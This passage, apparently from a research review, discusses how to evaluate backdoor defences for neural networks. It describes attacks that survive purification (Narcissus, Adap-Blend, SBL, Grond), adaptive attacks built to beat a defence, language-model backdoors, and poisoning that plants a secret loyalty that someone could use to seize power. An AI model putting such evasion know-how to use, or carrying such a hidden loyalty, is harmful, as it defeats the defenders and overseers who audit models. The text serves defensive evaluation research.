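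According to the paper, LMR prevents the backdoor from reactivating during later training. In the main experiments, however, that training is LMR's own fine-tuning on clean images, which is a much easier test than retraining on images that contain the trigger.

### What flatness predicts about reactivation

A flat backdoor should be easier to reactivate than a sharp one after the same amount of purification. Suppose a sharp backdoor works within a distance of 1.0 from the attacker's weights and a flat one within 2.5. If a defence moves both models by 3.0, both have a low ASR. Retraining must then move the weights back by 2.0 to restore the sharp backdoor, but only by 0.5 to restore the flat one. This assumes that retraining moves the weights straight back towards the attacker's.

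Nobody appears to have tested this prediction. Min and colleagues studied retraining with four attacks that aren't designed to find flat loss regions, while Peng and colleagues tested SBL but didn't retrain the purified models. To test the prediction directly, one could train one BadNets model with SBL and another normally, purify both so that their weights move equally far, and then retrain them on the same few triggered images.

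The closest existing evidence is about the flatness of the repaired model. Retraining raised the ASR of models repaired with FT-SAM back to between 72% and 100% on the ResNet-18 in the table. FT-SAM flattens the loss only on clean images, but to resist reactivation, a model must keep giving triggered images their true labels as its weights change. Exact purification trains for those labels directly, and the backdoor did not return in its models.

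## What a fair test of a defence must contain

Whether a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attacks, datasets and settings chosen to test it. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that these choices are usually narrow. Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. About 5% reported running time, and nine papers measured how well the attacks were hidden. The two most common test attacks were BadNets and Blend, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021.

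They report their best-known figure inconsistently. They write in their introduction that over 73% of defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion that 73% were evaluated *only* on those two. The introduction's version is more plausible, because they also found that most papers used three datasets.

### Harder tests

Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, using more than 170 days of computing time. They tested 16 defences against five attacks on four networks and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and the full ImageNet. They used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are.

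Narcissus, the attack that makes its trigger from features of the target class, worked on only one of the three datasets. The table gives its attack success rate (ASR) without any defence, in percent:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.08 | 82.39 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 83.96 | 0.72 |
| VGG-19 | 0.13 | 61.29 | 1.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 47.19 | 0.22 |

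A defence tested against Narcissus on ImageNet would have had no backdoor to remove, so its low ASR would have wrongly looked like a success. Abad and colleagues sensibly left such results out. They point out that one ImageNet class has too few images for the poisoning rates they used with other attacks. But Zeng and colleagues reached an ASR of 85.81% with Narcissus on Tiny-ImageNet by poisoning only 0.05% of the images, so having too few poisoned images may not fully explain the failure on ImageNet.

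AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, was just as inconsistent. Its ASR was at least 95% on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on ImageNet. The four researchers who introduced Grond, including Xu and Koffas, measured 100% on their 200-class ImageNet subset. All four also worked on the review, so inexperience with the attack probably doesn't explain the difference. An evaluator therefore has to report the undefended ASR for every combination of attack, dataset and network.

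On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus did work, Trap and Replace gave the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. This defence is designed to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network, which is then replaced. Two other defences, AIBD and Metasift, reduced the ASR further but left clean accuracy below 10%. Neural Cleanse and two newer methods for detecting backdoored models generally failed to detect Narcissus when the attack succeeded.

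A fair test must measure how a defence affects the accuracy of unpoisoned models. Trap and Replace removed Narcissus's class-derived trigger but left accuracy at 53%, compared with an average of about 80% for undefended networks. It also reduced the accuracy of unpoisoned models to 55.3%, so nearly all of the loss came from the defence itself. AIBD reduced unpoisoned models' accuracy to 3.6%, and Metasift reduced it to 12.6%. Without these figures, a reader could mistake the damage for evidence that Narcissus is inseparable from normal features.

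The ASR also means little when a defence has destroyed the model. On ImageNet, NAD left clean accuracy at 0.1%, the level of random guessing, and gave unpoisoned models an average ASR of 50%. This is probably because a broken network can give every image the same label. Its ASR is then 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise.

### How an average hides a failure

Xu and Koffas tested FT-SAM, the fine-tuning defence that shrinks large weights, against 12 earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. After the defence, the mean ASR was 5.40% and the median was 1.82%. Ten of the attacks fell below 6%, but Adap-Blend kept an ASR of 22.40% and Narcissus 23.98%. An attacker who knows which defence the victim uses will choose one of those two, so the worst case describes the risk better than the mean or the median.

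Grond, which spreads its backdoor over many neurons, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 80.07% against FT-SAM. Including it raises the mean ASR to only 11.1%. If the evaluator also added eight easy attacks, each with an ASR of 1%, the mean would fall to 7.3%, even though FT-SAM would be no better and Grond would still succeed about four times out of five.

The worst case also depends on the dataset. The table gives the ASR after FT-SAM, in percent, for five of the attacks:

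| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.84 | 0.48 | 2.21 |
| AdvDoor | 1.23 | 32.26 | 98.90 |
| SSDT | 0.60 | 0.00 | 76.00 |
| Narcissus | 23.98 | 54.55 | 83.37 |
| Grond | 80.07 | 71.84 | 95.05 |

AdvDoor seems to be one of the easier backdoors to remove on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet200 it was the hardest, even though it is older than Grond and is not designed to spread the backdoor. Xu and Koffas tested eight earlier attacks on ImageNet200. The median attack success rate was 1.63%, but three of the eight had rates of at least 76%.

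The dataset may not be the cause, because for ImageNet200 Xu and Koffas also switched from ResNet-18 to InceptionNeXt and shortened FT-SAM's training. The network alone probably isn't the cause, since FT-SAM removed a backdoor with the same kind of trigger from an InceptionNeXt network trained on CIFAR-10. A test would have to change the dataset and the training length one at a time to separate their effects.

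A threshold can also hide a defence's failure. FT-SAM counts as defeating Narcissus on CIFAR-10 under Xu and Koffas's 60% threshold, but not under the 15% threshold that Peng and colleagues use. If a paper reports the ASR itself, readers can apply either threshold.

Some benchmarks combine ASR and accuracy into a single score. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating is

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\big],$$

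where ΔA is the drop in ASR and ΔQ the drop in clean accuracy. A defence that cuts the ASR from 100% to 50% at no cost scores 0.75. So does one that cuts it to zero but lowers accuracy by 50 points. The first leaves a dangerous model and the second a useless one.

### One attack for each assumption

Adding more attacks helps little if they all fail for the same reason. A better test set includes one attack for each way a backdoor can violate the assumptions behind purification, along with a similar attack that lacks the property in question:

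| Property | Attack | Comparison | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger made from class features | Narcissus | Checkerboard | Data-only |
| Poison hidden in the representation | Adap-Blend | Blend with as many falsely labelled images | Data-only |
| Backdoor in a flat region | Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL) | The same trigger with ordinary training | Supply-chain |
| Backdoor spread over many neurons | Grond | Grond without its spreading step | Supply-chain |

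The comparisons show why a defence failed. If it removes Checkerboard but not Narcissus, the class features in the Narcissus trigger are the likely reason, because both triggers are faint clean-label patterns that cover the whole image. If it fails on both, it probably can't handle faint, image-wide patterns of any kind, and the evaluator can't tell whether class features made a difference.

Failure against Adap-Blend reveals a different weakness in each type of defence. If a dataset filter catches Blend but misses Adap-Blend, it relies on poisoned images forming a separate cluster. If a purification method removes Blend but not Adap-Blend, it probably needs the backdoor and normal features to be distinct at the start. The evaluator should keep the falsely labelled images to about 0.3% of CIFAR-10, because the attack is no longer well hidden at higher rates.

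When a fine-tuning defence removes ordinary BadNets but not the SBL version, it has probably moved the weights too little or in directions that leave the backdoor intact. The evaluator should test SBL with at least two different triggers, because trigger inversion alone can remove SBL with the BadNets trigger. The evaluator should also record how the loss on triggered images rises as the weights move, since nobody has directly measured how flat an SBL backdoor is.

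A defence that fails against Grond only when the attack includes its spreading step probably relies on finding a few unusual neurons or large weights. This test needs more than one network architecture, because Grond's resistance to defences varied widely between architectures.

Evaluators should test a defence against each attack under the conditions that attack was designed for. With SBL and Grond, the defender receives only a finished model and some clean images, which rules out dataset filters. With Narcissus and Adap-Blend, the defender may filter the data, change the training or repair the model afterwards. In these two cases, the evaluator must choose the victim's training settings without adjusting them to help the attack.

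Simple attacks should stay in the test set. Abad and colleagues found that one filter, Incompatibility Clustering, left the simple BadNets attack with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. An all-to-all attack is also useful for testing any defence that assumes a single target class.

### What the defence does when there is no backdoor

An evaluator needs an unpoisoned model for two checks. Testing it with the trigger at full test strength shows how much of the attack success rate comes from the poison, and applying the defence to it shows how much of the accuracy loss is unrelated to a backdoor.

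In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) built both checks into BackdoorBench. For each poisoned model, they trained a "twin" with the same settings and random seed but almost no poison (usually ten images, since BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero). They accepted a twin only if the trigger had an ASR of at most 5% on it. The twins for SIG and TrojanNN failed this check, so the results for those two attacks can't cleanly separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of the trigger.

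Ten poisoned images can be too many for a control model, because it may still partly learn the backdoor. With the Blend attack, control models trained on ten such images had an attack success rate of 11–16%, compared with 2–3% for models that had never seen the trigger. Xu, Xu and Zhu therefore had to use only one poisoned image.

They then ran each defence on both models. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, over 11 seeds. A negative number is a gain:

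| Defence | Loss on the BadNets model | Loss on its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU did more damage when there was no backdoor to remove. Their losses on the BadNets model therefore can't be read as the price of removing it. Plain fine-tuning, NAD and ANP did cost more on the poisoned model. If Q is clean accuracy and D the defence, the extra loss is

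$$\big[Q(\text{poisoned})-Q(D(\text{poisoned}))\big]-\big[Q(\text{twin})-Q(D(\text{twin}))\big].$$

Even this difference does not measure the effect of removal alone, because the BadNets models started about two points less accurate than their twins, and a defence may affect a weaker model differently. *TARE* doesn't cover Narcissus. Running the same comparison on Narcissus would show much better than the current figures whether removing a class-derived trigger must reduce accuracy.

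Starting with an undertrained model can also hide the accuracy that a defence loses. For three attacks, including WaNet, BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate during training, which leaves the models undertrained. Fine-tuning then completes the training and appears to improve accuracy while removing the backdoor. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed only this setting for WaNet, the average effect of three defences on the accuracy of the unpoisoned twins went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Making the opposite change for BadNets turned a loss of 0.50 into a gain of 2.08. Of the 48 defence papers that they read in full, two had based a claim of no accuracy loss on the undertrained models.

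### Accuracy class by class

Overall accuracy can stay high while a defence ruins accuracy on one class. The more classes there are, the less each one counts towards the overall figure, and small gains on other classes can hide the loss completely.

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses for six repair methods on three datasets. After ANP repaired a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell by 1.91 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points. In another test, a method called D3 removed the Input-Aware backdoor and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on one class fell by about 25 points.

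Checking only the target class would miss many of these losses. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was never the worst-affected class. Clean-label attacks gave similar but milder results. For example, when the pruning method RNP repaired a model with the label-consistent backdoor, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 2.05 points overall and by 13.80 points on the worst-affected class.

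The worst of 100 classes will show some loss by chance, especially since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by a full point. Comparing this loss with that of the worst class in a repaired unpoisoned model would show how much is due to chance and ordinary fine-tuning. Chance alone might explain a loss of five or ten points, but a 52-point loss is far too large for that.

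### Clean data, tuning and repeated runs

Many published defences get help that a real defender wouldn't have. In BackdoorBench, the evaluator chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the attack success rate (ASR) on the test set, which can't be measured without the trigger. When Xu, Xu and Zhu replaced this with a rule that never uses the ASR, the accuracy that an unpoisoned model lost to ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points in the BadNets experiments, and from 1.78 to 6.79 in the WaNet ones.

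Song and colleagues also used the ASR to choose which version of each repaired model to study, picking the most accurate version with an ASR of at most 10%. That is reasonable for showing that even a repair that looks good can damage individual classes, which was their purpose, but it would be a poor way to estimate what a defender could achieve.

A paper should state how many settings the researchers tried, what information they used to choose among them, and whether they tuned rival defences with the same effort. Default settings are fair in one sense, but they can penalise a method designed for another dataset. It would be most useful to report results both with the defaults and with settings chosen using only clean data.

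The amount of clean data matters as well. Fine-Pruning lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training set, and by 0.28 when the defender had all of it. Song and colleagues also cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that purification depends on where the clean images come from. A defender who downloaded a model may have only images similar to the training data, not a sample of it.

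Testing several poisoning rates prevents an evaluator from choosing one that happens to suit the defence. On CIFAR-100, Metasift's average ASR across attacks rose from 8.3% when the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data to 68.3% at 20%, while Trap and Replace's fell from 26.7% to 17.5%. For clean-label attacks, an evaluation should also report the share of the *target class* that the attacker poisoned, since 1% of CIFAR-100 is an entire class.

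A fair test also needs repeated runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied considerably for more than half. The evaluator should retrain the backdoored model from a new seed each time, because repeating only the repair leaves out the differences between backdoored models. The results should include the mean, the standard deviation and the worst run.

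A low ASR immediately after repair can also be misleading, so the evaluator should include the retraining test for dormant backdoors, with an unpoisoned model as a control. The results should also include running time, because several defences in the review didn't finish within ten hours on larger datasets.

### What makes an adaptive test credible

An attack designed to beat one defence may fail against another because of problems its designer could easily fix. Researchers who propose a defence should therefore try to break it themselves, but they have little incentive to try hard. They can claim to have considered an adaptive attacker after testing only one weak attack.

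*Plato's Form* (2026), for example, reports its adaptive test in some detail. Its defence, ProtoPurify, suppresses the parts of a language model that match a stored "prototype" of a backdoor. The adaptive attacker amplifies the backdoor signal in advance so that more of it survives. In one version of the test, the attacker knows only how the defence works, and in the other they also have the defender's exact prototype.

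Amplifying the signal by a factor of 1.5 reduced clean accuracy to 48.3%, and doubling it made the model incoherent, so the researchers used 1.2. At that factor, the ASR after purification was 8.6% on one dataset and 11.1% on another. When the prototype was leaked, the ASR stayed below 10%.

Stating what the attacker knows and reporting the failed versions are good practice. But the attacker with the prototype did no better than the one without it. Since an attacker can always ignore extra information, this suggests that the attacker made poor use of the prototype. The researchers also tried only one basic strategy. A more convincing test would optimise the backdoor against the defence's own calculation, provided the model still worked well afterwards.

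A credible adaptive test therefore fixes the defence first and gives the attacker its code and settings. The researchers then train the attack directly against whatever the defence measures, and try several strategies. They also confirm that each attack works without the defence and leaves clean accuracy intact. If no attack beats the defence, they should report how hard they searched, because two failed attempts are much weaker evidence for the defence than two hundred.

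*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does much of this and reports that its method was beaten. The method tries to name part of a suspect language model's trigger without running the model. It compares the model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned ones. Khilar wrote down the rule before building new triggers, and counted a success only if the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors. If those tests were independent, a true success rate as low as about 81% would be consistent with that result.

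Khilar then attacked the method. One strategy reduced its success to 0 of 16. Another, which used knowledge of what the method calculates, reduced it to 0 of 2 at every strength tried, while the backdoor still worked perfectly and clean accuracy didn't change. Khilar calls this the most serious result in the paper and reports it in the abstract.

The paper also describes a plausible repair that made the method worse, cutting its success on ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight. Khilar withdraws two claims from earlier drafts and admits choosing part of the rule after seeing one of the attacks, so that attack isn't a fully independent test. The evidence is still narrow, since it comes from one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters, with one or two seeds for each adaptive test. Even so, readers can tell where the method works and where it fails,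 which a table of average ASRs rarely shows.

### Whether these attackers are realistic

Testing a defence against demanding attacks may exaggerate the danger. SBL and Grond require the attacker to have full control of training. SBL protected backdoors less well on ImageNet-10 than on CIFAR-10, and Grond lost much of its resistance on some networks other than ResNet-18. Narcissus needs only 25 poisoned images in one set-up but has no effect in another. A defender who rejected every method that fails against one of these attacks might reject a method that would stop most real attacks.

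This criticism dates back to at least 2021, when *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that poisoning and backdoor attacks were highly sensitive to the test set-up and might not carry over to realistic settings. According to Wang's summary in *Reading Note*, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* argues that research often overstates what attackers can do. For example, it may assume they can alter a larger share of the training data than they could usually reach.

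He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that secure data collection, careful cleaning and several stages of training make it hard to insert poisoned data into a language model's training set or to control its effect. A poisoned document has to get past the filters, and what the model learns from it has to survive the later stages. This argument applies mainly to attackers who can only tamper with the training data. The same safeguards protect much less against a company insider or the supplier of a downloaded model.

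Hughes, Xing and colleagues make a different criticism of the research in a 2026 review on the forum LessWrong. They argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, because otherwise nobody would deploy it. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models of up to 70 billion parameters, many of which probably wouldn't pass. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of models fine-tuned on clean data. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak, meaning ordinary prompts could more easily get round their safety training.

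They therefore think that the usual research method, cheap fine-tuning on poisoned examples, is unrealistic. They also doubt that a real attacker would choose a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed behaviour, since newer models are more aware of their situation and could respond to subtler conditions. They plan to develop these criticisms in a second post.

These objections imply that standard tests may be too easy, yet the defences still did poorly on them. Two methods that search for prompts never recovered the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. A third, which also used the curvature of the model's loss, recovered it 42% of the time. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on crude backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones.

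They also claim that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do, because a model has countless harmless behaviours that also depend on a phrase, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. Khilar's method is a partial counterexample. It found triggers without that knowledge, but it relied on a trusted copy of the original model, and Khilar's backdoors may not count as well made by their standard.

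Others take the risk from capable attackers more seriously. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers poisoning that gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty, which someone could use to seize power. Possible attackers include a foreign state, an employee of an AI company and a misaligned AI system. Forethought calls it a rough research note, and it discusses what could happen without giving evidence of how often it does.

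Full control of training is also a plausible assumption, because anyone can train a model and upload it to a public repository, where Abad and colleagues expect some users to download and fine-tune it. Persuading a valuable target to use that model is harder, and the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure how likely that is.

Evaluators can report data-only and supply-chain attacks separately, so that their results are useful to people who disagree about the threat. A company that trains its own models on purchased images may reasonably accept a defence that stops Narcissus and Adap-Blend but fails against Grond, but that defence would be a poor choice for a company that downloads its models from strangers.
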